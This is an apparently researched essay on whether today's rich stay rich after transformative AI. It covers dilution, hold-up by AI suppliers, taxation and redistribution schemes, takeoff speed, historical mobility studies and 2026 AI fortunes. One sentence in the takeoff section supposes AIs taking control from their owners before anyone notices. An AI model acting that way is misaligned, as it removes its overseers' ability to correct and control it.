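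Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, recalls that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo. He thinks the chip designer Nvidia might be a good bet early on. But its work is purely intellectual, so a superintelligence could replace it, and investors would at some point want to move into physical capital. Since nobody knows when, he thinks index funds are safer than picking winners.

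An index fund protects a family's share of total wealth only if it includes the companies that grow fastest. Suppose listed companies hold 90% of productive wealth and private ones 10%, and the listed companies then grow tenfold while the private ones grow a hundredfold. A family with all its money in listed companies is ten times richer, but its share of the total has fallen by nearly half. If it had also owned a proportional stake in the private companies, its share would have stayed the same.

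People who are already rich sometimes happen to own the scarce resource that a new industry needs. The Duke of Bridgewater had coal under his land, and in the 1760s he built a canal to carry it to Manchester, which made him one of the richest men in Britain. Landowners near a good site for data centres might benefit in the same way, even if they know nothing about computing.

Carvalho describes how AI companies could take the profits of other businesses without buying them. A firm that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its operations around one AI system can't easily go back. The supplier can then raise its price until it collects most of the firm's profit, which economists call the hold-up problem. If the leading suppliers act together, the firm's only alternative is a worse system than its competitors use.

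This works only while good AI is hard to copy. If it becomes cheap, Carvalho expects people with established networks and plenty of capital to gain the most, because they can build market power in other industries. In the dotcom boom, investors expected Cisco to make enormous profits from supplying internet equipment, but the largest gains went to platforms such as Google and Amazon. Cheap AI might therefore hurt the owners of today's AI companies while helping most other rich people.

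### Owners outmanoeuvred by law and finance

Some of the rich could lose their property to others through legal steps that they didn't understand in time. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and has 100 million shares, and a family owns a tenth of them. The insiders who run the company sell themselves another 100 million shares at half price. The company is now worth $1.5 billion, including the $500 million in cash they paid, but each share is worth $7.50 instead of $10. The family's stake has fallen from $100 million to $75 million, although it still owns the same 10 million shares.

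Company law in most rich countries restricts deals as crude as this one. The worry is that AI will invent thousands of subtler ones, faster than courts or shareholders can follow. In Carvalho's example of how control can already separate from ownership, one person buys 51% of a company that buys 51% of other companies, which do the same again. That person can then control $300 billion of companies with a claim on only about 30% of their profits. Carvalho also suspects that people who depend on AI agents might be unable to tell, or prove, that somebody had made those agents work less well for them.

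But owners would have AI too. A small shareholder who can't afford a lawyer today might soon have an excellent AI lawyer for a few dollars, which would make many existing tricks harder. Still, the outcome would depend on whose lawyer is better. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* makes the same point about competition between countries: in fields such as financial trading, no fixed level of AI is good enough, because the result depends on the opponent's AI. The people with the best systems would probably gain at the expense of heirs with ordinary fortunes and little interest in managing them. This is speculation so far, since nobody has documented large losses of this kind.

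### Voters who tax and redistribute

Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that wealth rankings will become fixed. AI might kill everyone, or a benevolent superintelligence might equalize wealth. There might be almost nothing left worth buying, or people might live in virtual worlds where anyone can be rich. Space colonists might settle among people about as rich as themselves. If a fortune is split among four children, who each split their share among four more, each grandchild gets a sixteenth, although he doubts this would matter much because some rich families would stay small. Saving could also create new gaps. If returns were briefly a thousandfold a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million after one year. Finally, he finds it "pretty likely" that governments will tax the rich.

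A modest tax could have a large effect if it lasted. Suppose everyone earns the same return and reinvests all of it, and the government takes 2% of every fortune each year and divides the money equally. If x is a family's wealth as a multiple of the average, then after t years

x(t) − 1 = 0.98ᵗ × (x(0) − 1)

Under the tax, a family that starts with 1,000 times the average wealth has about 500 times the average after 34 years and about 130 times after a century, whatever the rate of return. The tax brings everyone closer to the average but doesn't change their rank, so voters who wanted new people at the top would need another policy.

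Raising the money may be hard. According to Zvi, Trammell and Patel would start with large inheritance taxes and also consider a wealth tax, a minimum rate of spending for the very rich and taxes on natural resources. Zvi objects that inheritance taxes raise nothing if the rich stop dying, and that a spending rule would lead to enormous waste. He thinks a wealth tax could work on one planet if the people with power wanted it. Until then, rich people can move away. Carvalho cites France, which raised its top income tax rates steeply in 2013, lost many of its highest earners, collected very little and dropped the policy the next year.

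*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals for distributing tax revenue, rather than the taxes themselves. It examines how much control each proposal gives ordinary people over the machines that produce the income.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Yearly gifts from robot owners, who expect the same of one another | The owners |
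| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates |
| Universal basic services | Free services, including food and housing | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on capital that the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling | Each citizen, as a shareholder |
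| Basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines, with a device to redirect, stop or destroy them | Each citizen, directly |

People on a basic income depend on the state to keep paying and on companies to keep obeying the state. A sovereign wealth fund is a little safer, because a shareholder still receives dividends if the company moves abroad. Basic capital removes the state as a go-between. Kill switches would let people halt production as strikers do now. Trammell and Ho admit this idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly, but they include it to show how far control could go. They know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

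A government could also hand out cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why that might not be enough. People who grew up expecting wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone, including people who wouldn't have bought shares themselves, from a few very powerful owners. And a large fund can invest in private companies that aren't open to small savers.

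Carvalho doubts that ordinary people would keep enough power to get any of this. His argument is verbal, but a small formula captures its logic. Let Y be total output, λ the fraction of it that people without capital can stop by refusing to work, and U the damage the elite expects from riots or revolution. The most that a purely selfish elite would give up to keep the peace is

λY + U

Carvalho points out that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accepted democracy and welfare states largely to prevent unrest. Suppose output is 100, and elites would lose half of it if workers withheld their labor and another 10 through unrest. They would then concede up to 60 to avoid those losses. AI could reduce the first loss by replacing workers and the second by making protest harder. Carvalho reports that local governments in China have responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition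 systems, and that researchers found these purchases reduced unrest.

Suppose AI cuts λ to 1% and U to zero but raises output a hundredfold. The elite would then concede up to 100, so people without capital could receive more than before even as their share of output fell from 60% to 1%. If λ also fell to zero, they would depend on the elite's kindness, and kill switches are one way to prevent that by keeping λ above zero.

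Carvalho also thinks governments could run short of things to tax. A family with a car factory now pays tax on its profits, wages and purchases. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. He presents all this as an unlikely worst case.

Trammell and Ho reply that every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. This is good evidence that people can keep receiving transfers after their labour stops being useful. However, most workers have a selfish reason to support pensions because they expect to be old one day, whereas few of the very rich expect to become poor and need transfers themselves.

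Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* argues that greater inequality gives elites more reason to resist democracy, because voters stand to gain more from redistribution and the rich stand to lose more. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* warns of a loop in which inequality weakens democracy through elite influence and corruption, and a weakened democracy can't reduce inequality. Public pressure may also come late. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, reports that many people fear AI will take their jobs, but a majority seems optimistic about its overall effect. AI's need for expensive computing also gives technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators.

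But the rich may not act together. In a model by the economist Saint-Paul, oligarchs who sell luxuries favour policies that sustain a middle class, presumably because poor people don't buy luxuries, while those who sell necessities prefer automation with very little redistribution.

Leicht is more optimistic about American voters, whose government can tax AI companies, seize them or ban automation. He expects the companies to support concessions to avoid something worse. The 193 countries without a leading AI company have nothing comparable to tax or seize. A Belgian voter might lose a job to an American AI while taxes on the company's profits fund a basic income for Americans.

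### Human work that people still want

Today's rich could also lose their lead if ordinary people kept earning good money and could still build wealth by saving. Some buyers will prefer a human singer or nurse even if a machine is better. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* allows for a "relational economy" in which companies pay people to put a human face on a service, or keep doctors to take the legal blame when an AI makes a mistake, but it describes these as dead-end jobs.

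Economists often add that people can find work even if AI is better at everything, because AI will be busy with whatever it does best. This principle, called comparative advantage, is correct, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, which is less than the price of a meal, an employer who cares only about the result won't pay a person more than that.

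Zvi thinks many economists assume that some leftover task will need people, and never picture an AI that is better and cheaper at every task. Zvi quotes a commentator, Paul Crowley, who says that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made this mistake in an interview with Patel. Zvi also questions the assumption that most spending will come from humans. A person may want a human waiter, but an AI company buying electricity has no reason to prefer human workers. If such companies do most of the buying, human work could survive as a small part of a huge economy.

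A preference for human workers over AI may still be enough to give people a decent living. It could produce new fortunes that rival the old ones only if it were strong among the very rich.

People also need to keep learning skills that someone will pay for, and Carvalho worries that they won't. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant in programming competitions, and its successor beat 85% of entrants in 2023. A student who sees these results has less reason to learn programming, so the next generation of programmers may be weaker and easier to replace, even if AI stops improving.

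### What the speed of takeoff changes

The table compares slow and fast takeoff. Its entries are judgements, since neither has happened.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time to buy in | Years, though the best companies may stay private | Almost none, so existing stakes decide who gains |
| Time for rivals to copy | Probably enough, unless each lead helps to win the next | Possibly none |
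| Time for voters to act | One or two national elections | No election |
| Survival of property law | Likely at first, with gradual changes | Up to whoever controls the AI |
| Chance that one firm or state takes everything | Lower | Higher |

How much time competitors have to copy a leader depends on how long the lead lasts. According to Leicht, a few American firms had a two-month head start in using the most capable AI model in late May 2026. Competitors could recover from a delay like that in a five-year takeoff, although Leicht warns that repeated delays might compound. A six-week takeoff would be over before competitors got the model.

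If several companies and governments have similar AI, nobody can easily overthrow the state. Alexander compares this to the present, when no group can assemble enough powerful people for a coup. A slow takeoff thus makes the rich less likely to lose everything to one winner with overwhelming force. It also gives people time to find and correct mistakes, so AIs are less likely to take control from their owners before anyone notices. But a slow takeoff doesn't prevent gradual dilution. In the leak formula, ten doublings reduce the old owners' share by the same amount whether the doublings take ten months or thirty years.

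A slow takeoff makes the other four routes more likely. Value has time to move from one bottleneck to the next, and new companies have time to grow around each one, though the old rich also have time to buy shares in them. Legal manoeuvres usually take years and need courts and contracts that still work. Human labour also stays valuable for longer, so some people can still earn their way up before automation is complete.

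Property law could change a good deal even in a peaceful, slow takeoff. The technology writer Ben Thompson, whom Zvi quotes, finds it odd to imagine fantastically capable AI still governed by the property laws of 2025. He expects people's understanding of property to shift considerably as abundance grows. Voters would have time to write that shift into law, but perhaps not much, since a three-year takeoff that began just after an American presidential election could end before the next one. Carvalho adds that the AI sector could absorb much of the economy in small steps that attract little political attention.

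Voters would have the most power to tax wealth early in the transition, while employers still needed their labour, but the strongest reason to do it later, once machines had taken over most paid work. A sovereign wealth fund that bought shares early would partly solve this problem, because the public would already own some of the machines when its labour was no longer needed.

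## Historical evidence on families that kept or lost their position

Historians know about the decline of the Roman senators mostly from a few families who left letters and chronicles. Tax and probate records from later periods cover thousands of families, including poor ones, so economists can measure how quickly an advantage fades. A few unusual episodes, in which families suddenly lost or won a great deal of money, help show whether families stayed on top because of their money or because of their skills and connections.

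### How fast an advantage fades

Suppose a family has ten times typical wealth. If the intergenerational elasticity is 0.4, its children will on average have 2.5 times typical wealth (10 to the power 0.4) and its grandchildren about 1.4 times. If the elasticity is 0.75, the grandchildren will still have about 3.7 times typical wealth.

| Generations later | Elasticity 0.4 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
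| 1 | 2.5 times typical | 5.6 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 | 1.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 5 | 1.02 times | 1.7 times |

Economists who compare parents with their children often estimate that about 40 or 50 percent of a family's advantage passes to the next generation. Some of those who follow surnames estimate about 75 percent. The difference compounds over generations. At the lower rate, little of a rich family's advantage is left after a century, while at the higher rate the great-great-grandchildren are still clearly better off than their neighbours.

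The table assumes that grandparents matter only through parents. Solon (2018) warns in *What Do We Know So Far About Multigenerational Mobility?* that theory gives no reason to assume this, and the evidence is mixed. Several American studies found that information about grandparents had no predictive value after accounting for parents. In the Swedish city of Malmö, among men whose fathers had earned the same, those whose grandfathers had earned 10% more earned about 0.8% more on average, though the estimate is imprecise. In rural China, educated grandparents made a child much less likely to drop out of school if they lived in the same house, but made little difference if they lived elsewhere or had died.

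### England since 1858

Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, mostly used rare surnames instead of five-generation family trees, which are slow to build. They collected the wealth at death of 21,618 adults in England and Wales who had one of 634 surnames, each with at most 40 holders in 1881. People who shared one of these surnames were often relatives.

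Clark and Cummins then sorted the surnames by the average wealth of bearers who died between 1858 and 1887. The rich names included Angerstein and Bazalgette. They drew candidates for the poor names from lists of long-term workhouse inmates and people charged with crimes. For each later generation, they averaged the wealth of everyone who died with one of those names, whoever their parents were. They measured wealth in logarithms, relative to people called Brown, a common surname of average status. The rich names averaged 5.23 in the first generation and 3.31 in the next, which gives an elasticity of 0.63 (3.31 divided by 5.23).

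The table turns their logarithms back into multiples of typical wealth.

| Year of death | Rich surnames | Prosperous surnames | Poor surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858–1887 | 187 | 21 | 0.53 |
| 1888–1917 | 27 | 12 | 0.65 |
| 1918–1952 | 10 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 1953–1987 | 5 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 1999–2011 | 4 | 3 | 0.90 |

The elasticity for the rich and prosperous names averaged 0.74 across all generations. Clark and Cummins could also identify the father for about a fifth of the sample. Comparing fathers with their children gave an elasticity of only 0.43 to 0.50, depending on which fathers they included.

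Neither figure fell over time, even though the top rate of inheritance tax rose from about 4% for people who died between 1858 and 1887 to an average of 69% for those who died between 1960 and 1993. Britain also introduced compulsory schooling and a welfare state in between. Taxes may matter less than people think, but the estate records are incomplete. They leave out gifts made during life, which rich families had more reason to make as the tax rose, and the early valuations also left out land. The published article, Clark and Cummins (2015), uses a smaller sample of 18,869 people and still finds a significant correlation between the wealth of families five generations apart.

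England's rich families did not, on average, keep their place in the elite, though their descendants had a better than average chance of being comfortable. People with the rich surnames started out among roughly the top 5% of estates. By the fourth generation their average wealth was below the 80th percentile, and many of them died with little or nothing.

These data also start late, with a first group born around 1815 on average, when factories were already spreading. Clark and Cummins went further back, tracing rare surnames among students at Oxford and Cambridge from 1170 to 2012. They estimated the persistence of educational status at 0.7 to 0.9 per generation and found it much the same before and after industrialisation. If they are right, the industrial revolution changed how English families made their money but had little effect on how fast they rose and fell.

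### Florence after six centuries

In 1427 the government of Florence, short of money after wars with Milan, surveyed the property of every household. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared that survey with the city's tax records for 2011. The survey covers about 10,000 families with 1,900 surnames. About 800 of those surnames also appear in the 2011 records, shared by about 52,000 taxpayers.

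They assume that a modern Florentine is more likely to descend from a person of 1427 with the same surname than from one with a different surname, but they can't show that any particular taxpayer descends from anyone in the survey. The assumption is more plausible in Florence than it would be for people named Smith in London, because Italian surnames are unusually varied and many are local to one city. As a check, they shuffled the surnames among the modern taxpayers a million times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave a link as strong as the real one.

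In Florence, the elasticity of earnings between 1427 and 2011 is about 0.04. Descendants of families at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn about 5% more today than descendants of families at the 10th. The elasticity for property wealth is lower, at 0.02 to 0.03, but the same comparison gives a larger gap of 12% because wealth was much more unequal than earnings to begin with. In a 2016 headline about an early version of this work, the Wall Street Journal said that the wealthy of Florence were the same families as 600 years before. A 5% difference in earnings is far too small to support that claim, and is remarkable only because any difference remains after so long.

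Some of the underlying numbers are rough. Barone and Mocetti estimated earnings in 1427 from people's occupations. They estimated modern wealth from property income, which leaves out shares. They also had no data on families who left the city or died out. When they assumed that the missing families had kept no advantage, the elasticities dropped to 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth.

But even the lower figures are far higher than they would be if each generation had kept half of its advantage, which would have left about two millionths of it after 19 generations. Barone and Mocetti suggest that mobility in Florence was much lower in the past. Surnames explained more of the differences in income in the fifteenth century than they do now. An elasticity slightly above 0.9 until the nineteenth century, followed by a decline to today's 0.5, would fit the result. If grandparents had their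 own influence, as they perhaps did in Malmö, an elasticity slightly above 0.6 would be enough.

People whose surname was common among lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths in 1427, all well-paid trades, were slightly more likely to be in the same trade in 2005. The effect is tiny, but it hints that families passed on contacts or trade knowledge as well as property.

### Do surname averages exaggerate?

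Clark thinks that comparing fathers with children exaggerates mobility. In his view, a person's wealth at death is partly underlying status, which Clark and Cummins call social competence, and partly luck, which children don't inherit. A capable man who goes bankrupt at 60 will look poor in the records, yet his children may do well. Averaging over hundreds of people with similar surnames cancels out the luck and leaves the underlying status. In symbols, if each generation keeps a fraction b of its underlying advantage, and a fraction θ of the variation in measured wealth is underlying status, the elasticity n generations apart is

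θ × bⁿ

Luck reduces the elasticity only once, however many generations pass. With b at 0.72, the predicted elasticity is about 0.31 between grandfathers and grandchildren and a little over 0.2 between great-grandfathers and great-grandchildren. In the English families that Clark and Cummins could link, the elasticities were 0.29 and 0.26. Compounding the father-to-child elasticity of 0.43 would have given 0.19 and 0.08.

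Torche and Corvalan (2016), in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data*, answer that a surname average measures something different from the fortunes of individuals. The elasticity for a whole population is a weighted average of two others:

β = (share of variance within groups) × β within + (share between groups) × β between

In Florence in 1427, surnames accounted for about 10% of the variation in earnings. If the same were true today, with an elasticity of 0.75 between surnames and 0.4 among people who share one, the figure for the whole population would be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.75, or about 0.44. The surname result would then be correct, but we could learn little from it about most of the differences between families.

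Torche and Corvalan add that a surname group can stay rich for reasons unrelated to ability. Its members may live in a rich region, for example, or help one another get good jobs. Clark's choice of especially high- and low-status groups also affects his estimate of how strongly status persists across generations, and other choices of groups can produce a lower estimate than the one for individuals.

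Raj Chetty and his co-authors, who studied American tax records, object that Clark's distinctive surnames often pick out ethnic groups. The gap between two such groups can close slowly, because of discrimination for example, while individuals within each group move up and down quickly. Barone and Mocetti report that in the American data, surname averages gave results close to the ordinary ones when all rare surnames were used, and clearly higher ones only for very common surnames. So using rare names doesn't inflate the figure by itself, but choosing rare names that were once very rich or very poor might. Several of the rich English names belonged to Huguenot or Jewish families, who did business with one another and often married within their community.

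Kelly Vosters tested, without using surnames, Clark's idea that income is just a noisy measure of underlying status. If he were right, combining a father's income with his education and occupation should reduce the noise and raise the estimated elasticity towards 0.75. In American data, the estimate barely rose.

Clark and Cummins fairly answer part of this criticism by noting that their averages include unrelated people, women who took the name at marriage and people with no children, all of which should make persistence look weaker than it is. They also point out that an employer could not infer status from most of the English surnames (Rothschild is an exception). But their best evidence, the slow decline in correlations across grandparents and great-grandparents, fits other explanations too. Solon shows that influential grandparents or lasting differences between groups would produce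 the same pattern. Ordinary errors in the data would also produce it. If the true correlations with parents, grandparents and great-grandparents were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and a fifth of the measured variation were noise, the measured correlations would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

Clark went much further in *The Son Also Rises*, claiming that persistence is about 0.75 in nearly every society and period, and that institutions such as the Swedish welfare state did nothing to change it. Few specialists accept that. In an early version of his survey, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How universal are rates of social mobility across time and societies?* (2015), Solon says that Clark's results "do not reflect a universal law", because other surname studies often find much lower figures.

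The lower figure of 0.4 to 0.5 is the relevant one for a family wondering about its own children. Over a century or more, advantages in England and Florence faded more slowly than that figure implies, and the dispute is mostly about why.

### Landowners, industrialists and the Forbes 400

We can learn little from surname averages about the very top, where a few hundred people may own an enormous amount. The historian William Rubinstein, whose list of large estates supplied many of Clark and Cummins's rich surnames, studied Britain's richest people in *Men of Property* (1981). He found that landowners made up more than half of them until about 1880, roughly a century after the first large cotton mills. The largest business fortunes came more often from trade and banking, especially in London, than from factories.

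Industry helped many British landowners for a long time, because growing cities needed their land and factories needed their coal. Cheap American grain, which railways and steamships brought to Britain from the 1870s, hurt them most. Farm rents fell, and so did the value of estates that had looked like the safest asset in the country. Heavier death duties followed, and many families sold land after the First World War. Owners of land in central London did much better than owners of wheat fields, and the Duke of Westminster's family is still among the richest in Britain.

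Rubinstein's comparison is less reliable for landowners, because probate valuations ignored land for most of the nineteenth century and he had to estimate their wealth from a government survey of land ownership in the 1870s. Historians also disagree about how separate landowners were from the business rich. Rubinstein thought few of the newly rich bought large estates, while F. M. L. Thompson argued that many did. If Thompson was right, some of the landed families at the top in 1880 were recent arrivals whose money came from business.

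Turnover among America's richest has been much faster. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) found that only 34 people from Forbes magazine's first list of the 400 richest Americans, published in 1982, were still on the list in 2014. *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth among the Richest Americans* (Kaplan and Rauh, 2013) found that the share of the list who had built their own businesses rose from about 40% in 1982 to about 69% in 2011, while the share who had grown up rich fell from 60% to 32%. Most of the newcomers grew up comfortably, often in the upper middle class, and the share from poor families hardly changed.

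The count of 34 exaggerates how many families lost their money, partly because many of the people on the first list were old and have since died. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, died in 1992, but four of his heirs were in the top ten in 2014. The fortune needed to make the list also rose, from about $75 million in 1982 to $1.55 billion in 2014. To stay on the list, a fortune at the bottom had to grow by 9.9% a year for 32 years, after taxes and spending and without being split among heirs. A family whose $75 million grew at 5% a year would still have been very rich in 2014, with about $357 million, but far short of the amount needed to make the list.

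The richest Americans' share of national wealth rose over the same period, even before the AI fortunes made since 2022. Wealth in America thus became more concentrated while there was a good deal of turnover at the top, as in the reshuffled future of the five families.

### Families that lost their wealth

Rich parents tend to pass on money, education, habits and useful friends together, so the correlations between parents and children in all of these records can't show which of these advantages mattered. Historical accidents have occasionally separated the advantages from one another.

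People held as slaves made up roughly half of the South's recorded wealth in 1860. The American Civil War led to emancipation, which wiped out that wealth without compensation to owners in the Confederate states. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses census records to compare white Southern households that were equally rich before the war but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. For example, one family might have had most of its money in slaves and another in land or a business.

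By 1870, the households that had owned more slaves had become substantially poorer than the others. Their sons had almost caught up with the other group's sons by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson think marriages and connections to other elite families may have helped. They found less evidence that the sons had inherited business skills.

The comparison is between two groups of rich white families, so it shows that slaveholders' sons recovered relative to other Southern elites, in a region that had become much poorer than the North. The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so the later results rely on substitutes such as occupation. Slave ownership was also not random. Former slaveholders often kept their land, and within a few decades white Southerners had taken the vote away from most Black men and passed laws that kept Black farm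 workers' wages low. Some of these families' apparent resilience may have come from the return of a political system that favoured them.

In the early 1950s, China's Communist Party took land from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to poorer families. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, schools and universities closed for long periods, and officials discriminated against people whose families had a bad class label. *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, a working paper by Alesina, Seror and colleagues first released in 2020, studies the consequences. It combines archival records from before and during land reform with modern censuses and a household survey with questions about grandparents' class.

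The old elite's advantage in income and education largely disappeared in the generation that grew up under the revolution, but it returned in the next. The grandchildren of the old elite earn 16% or 17% more than other people, depending on the version of the paper, and have about 11% more years of schooling. They are also more likely to think that hard work brings success, and they object less to inequality. Alesina and colleagues found evidence that families passed on knowledge and values, and that networks of relatives survived.

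A 16% advantage is far smaller than the one a landlord's family had in 1940. The figures also leave out everyone who died in the violence or fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong, and those people might have done better or worse than those who stayed. The grandchildren recovered after 1978, when China let markets return and education began to pay again. If China had kept Maoist wages, the same values and knowledge would probably have earned them very little.

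### Families that won wealth by chance

If money itself keeps families on top, giving money to random families should help their children. In 1832 Georgia held a lottery for land that it was taking from the Cherokee. Nearly every adult white man in the state took part, and a little under one in five won. Winners could sell their plots immediately, and a plot was worth about as much as everything the typical man owned. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, searched for winners' names among fathers in the 1850 census and followed their families for nearly fifty years.

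An earlier paper by Bleakley and Ferrie found that in 1850 the winners were still richer than the losers, by an amount close to the median wealth at the time. But the extra wealth mainly moved men from the middle of the distribution to the top, and there were about as many poor men among the winners as among the losers. Winners had slightly more children and didn't send them to school any more often. Their sons grew up no richer and no more literate than the losers' sons, and their grandchildren were no more likely to attend school.

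If a father's wealth fully explained why rich men have rich sons, then at an elasticity of 0.4, doubling it should have made the sons about 32% richer (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). Bleakley and Ferrie found no such increase. However, matching people by name produces some false matches, which would hide part of any effect. The Civil War also came before the sons' later wealth could be measured, and it may have destroyed much of their inheritance.

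Sweden has much better records. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) linked a large sample of lottery players to government data on their children. It compared winners of large prizes with players who had the same chance of winning in the same draw, so luck alone determined who won. The prizes had almost no effect on most of the children's outcomes, including school results and skills, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Winners' children used somewhat more health care in the years after the win and may have been less likely to become obese.

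Swedish children already had free schools and universities and nearly free health care, so their parents had less to buy for them. A similar lottery in a country where parents pay for these services might have given a different result. The study also measured children's health and abilities, but children can inherit wealth regardless of either.

Inheritance matters a good deal. *Poor Little Rich Kids?* (2020), by Black, Devereux and colleagues, compared the wealth of Swedish adoptees with that of their biological and adoptive parents. Even before they had inherited anything, the adoptees' wealth resembled that of their adoptive parents much more than that of their biological parents, and inheritances made the resemblance stronger. This fits poorly with Clark's suspicion that genes are the main reason families keep their position. It also limits what the lotteries can show, because money may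 do little for children's abilities and still greatly increase their wealth.

### If skill stopped earning income

Families in the American South and in China lost most of their money but regained a good part of their position through things that nobody could confiscate. Families in Georgia gained money but nothing else, and their sons did no better than other men's sons. These cases suggest that skills, habits and connections did much to keep families on top, with connections perhaps mattering most in the South. But these advantages helped mainly because people could turn them into income. A planter's son with no money could still become a merchant or a lawyer, and a landlord's granddaughter could pass an exam and get a well-paid job.

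Under full automation, neither route would be open to a ruined family. Relatives might still help, but only if they had kept their own property, and a single policy could take it from all of them at once. Marrying a rich person would help more than ever, though rich people might have less reason to marry a clever person without money.

Habits might matter differently if machines did all the work. The grandchildren of the Chinese elite valued hard work and education, which would then earn nothing. Thrift would still build wealth, and at the high returns that Trammell and Patel consider, it would matter much more than it did in nineteenth-century England. Connections could also remain valuable as long as people decide who may invest in private companies and who gets government contracts.

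The lottery results are even harder to apply to an AI takeoff. In Georgia, the sons of men who won land and of men who didn't all worked for a living, and within one generation their work and luck could outweigh the effect of the prize. If nobody worked for a living, a family that kept and reinvested its prize could stay ahead of its neighbours permanently.

A slow takeoff would probably leave too few years of paid work for families to recover as the Southern slaveholding families did. Slavery ended in 1865, and the slaveholders' sons had almost caught up by 1900, 35 years later. In a takeoff lasting five or ten years, a family that lost its fortune at the start would have to rebuild it before its children finished school.

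## Who has gained wealth from the AI boom so far

The present AI boom began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The four years since then are long enough to see whose wealth has grown and whether they were already rich, but too short to compare parents with their children.

### Who owned shares when the boom began

AI has made people rich mostly by raising the value of companies, and few Americans owned much stock before the boom. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2023, the richest 1% of households held 54% of the publicly traded shares owned by Americans, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorer half held 1%. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.9 for share ownership, well above the 0.75 for all wealth.

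If every share rose by the same percentage, an average household in the top 1% would gain $2,700 for every dollar that an average household in the poorer half gained.

Companies that aren't on the stock market have even fewer owners, and their share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel's example was Elon Musk's AI company xAI, in which the sultan of Oman could invest but an American worker's retirement account could not. Retirement accounts can invest now, because SpaceX bought xAI and then listed on the stock market in June 2026, but SpaceX was already worth $1.77 trillion by then.

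### Old billionaires and new ones

Forbes magazine's list of the world's billionaires, published in March 2026, included 86 people with AI fortunes. According to Financial Express' *From Edwin Chen to Aravind Srinivas* (2026), 45 of them were new to the list and at least 41 had appeared on it before. The two dozen newcomers the article names had all founded or co-founded companies.

Newcomers made up 45 of the 86 billionaires Forbes counted, but they held only a small part of the group's wealth of about $2.9 trillion. The richest newcomer, Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI, was worth $18 billion. Even if all 45 had been that rich, they would have had $810 billion, leaving at least 72% for the existing billionaires. Their real share was probably above 90%, since the two dozen named newcomers had about $79 billion between them. However, many of the existing billionaires made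 much of their money before the boom, from things like search advertising, and Forbes counts their whole fortunes.

The Forbes 400, which covers only Americans, looks similar. Minfin's *Anthropic обійшла OpenAI за виручкою* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue") reports that 34 people joined the list for the first time in 2026, and that 15 of them made their money in AI. The list's total wealth rose from $6.6 trillion to $8 trillion in a year. The third-richest newcomer had $17.1 billion, so all 34 together had at most about $600 billion. People who had been on the list before therefore held at least $7.4 trillion, $800 billion more than the whole list was worth a year earlier.

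Turnover was not especially fast either. Thirty-four newcomers make up 8.5% of the list. Between 1982 and 2014, all but 34 of the original 400 people dropped off, an average loss of about 7.4% a year. That figure understates normal yearly turnover because some people drop off and come back.

Young members of the list are a partial exception. Financial Express' *Top 10 Youngest Billionaires in 2026* (2026) counts a record ten people under 40, up from four the year before. Seven of the ten are newcomers whose money comes from AI. Only one, Lukas Walton, inherited his fortune. He is a grandson of Walmart's founder and the richest of the ten, with $44.4 billion.

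At the very top, the AI boom has mostly added to the fortune of Elon Musk, who already headed the Forbes 400 in 2022. By November 2026 he was worth about $900 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). John D. Rockefeller's fortune at its height equalled about 2% of American GDP, which would be roughly $600 billion today. Dario Amodei made this comparison in January, when he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

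### Who owns Anthropic

Lists of billionaires leave out companies, governments and pension funds, which own a large part of the AI industry. The best information on these owners comes from Anthropic, Amodei's company, because it had to publish its main shareholders before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' stock options and other shares not yet issued.

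| Holder | Value at $83 a share | Part of the $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | $308 billion | 21% |
| Seven cofounders | $139 billion | 9% |
| Other employees | $232 billion | 15% |
| Everyone else | about $820 billion | 55% |

The employees' figure comes from Fore. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the figures for the cofounders and for Amazon and Google, which are scaled down slightly here from the price a day after trading began. By these figures, the people who built the company own about a quarter of it, and those who supplied money or computing power own most of the rest.

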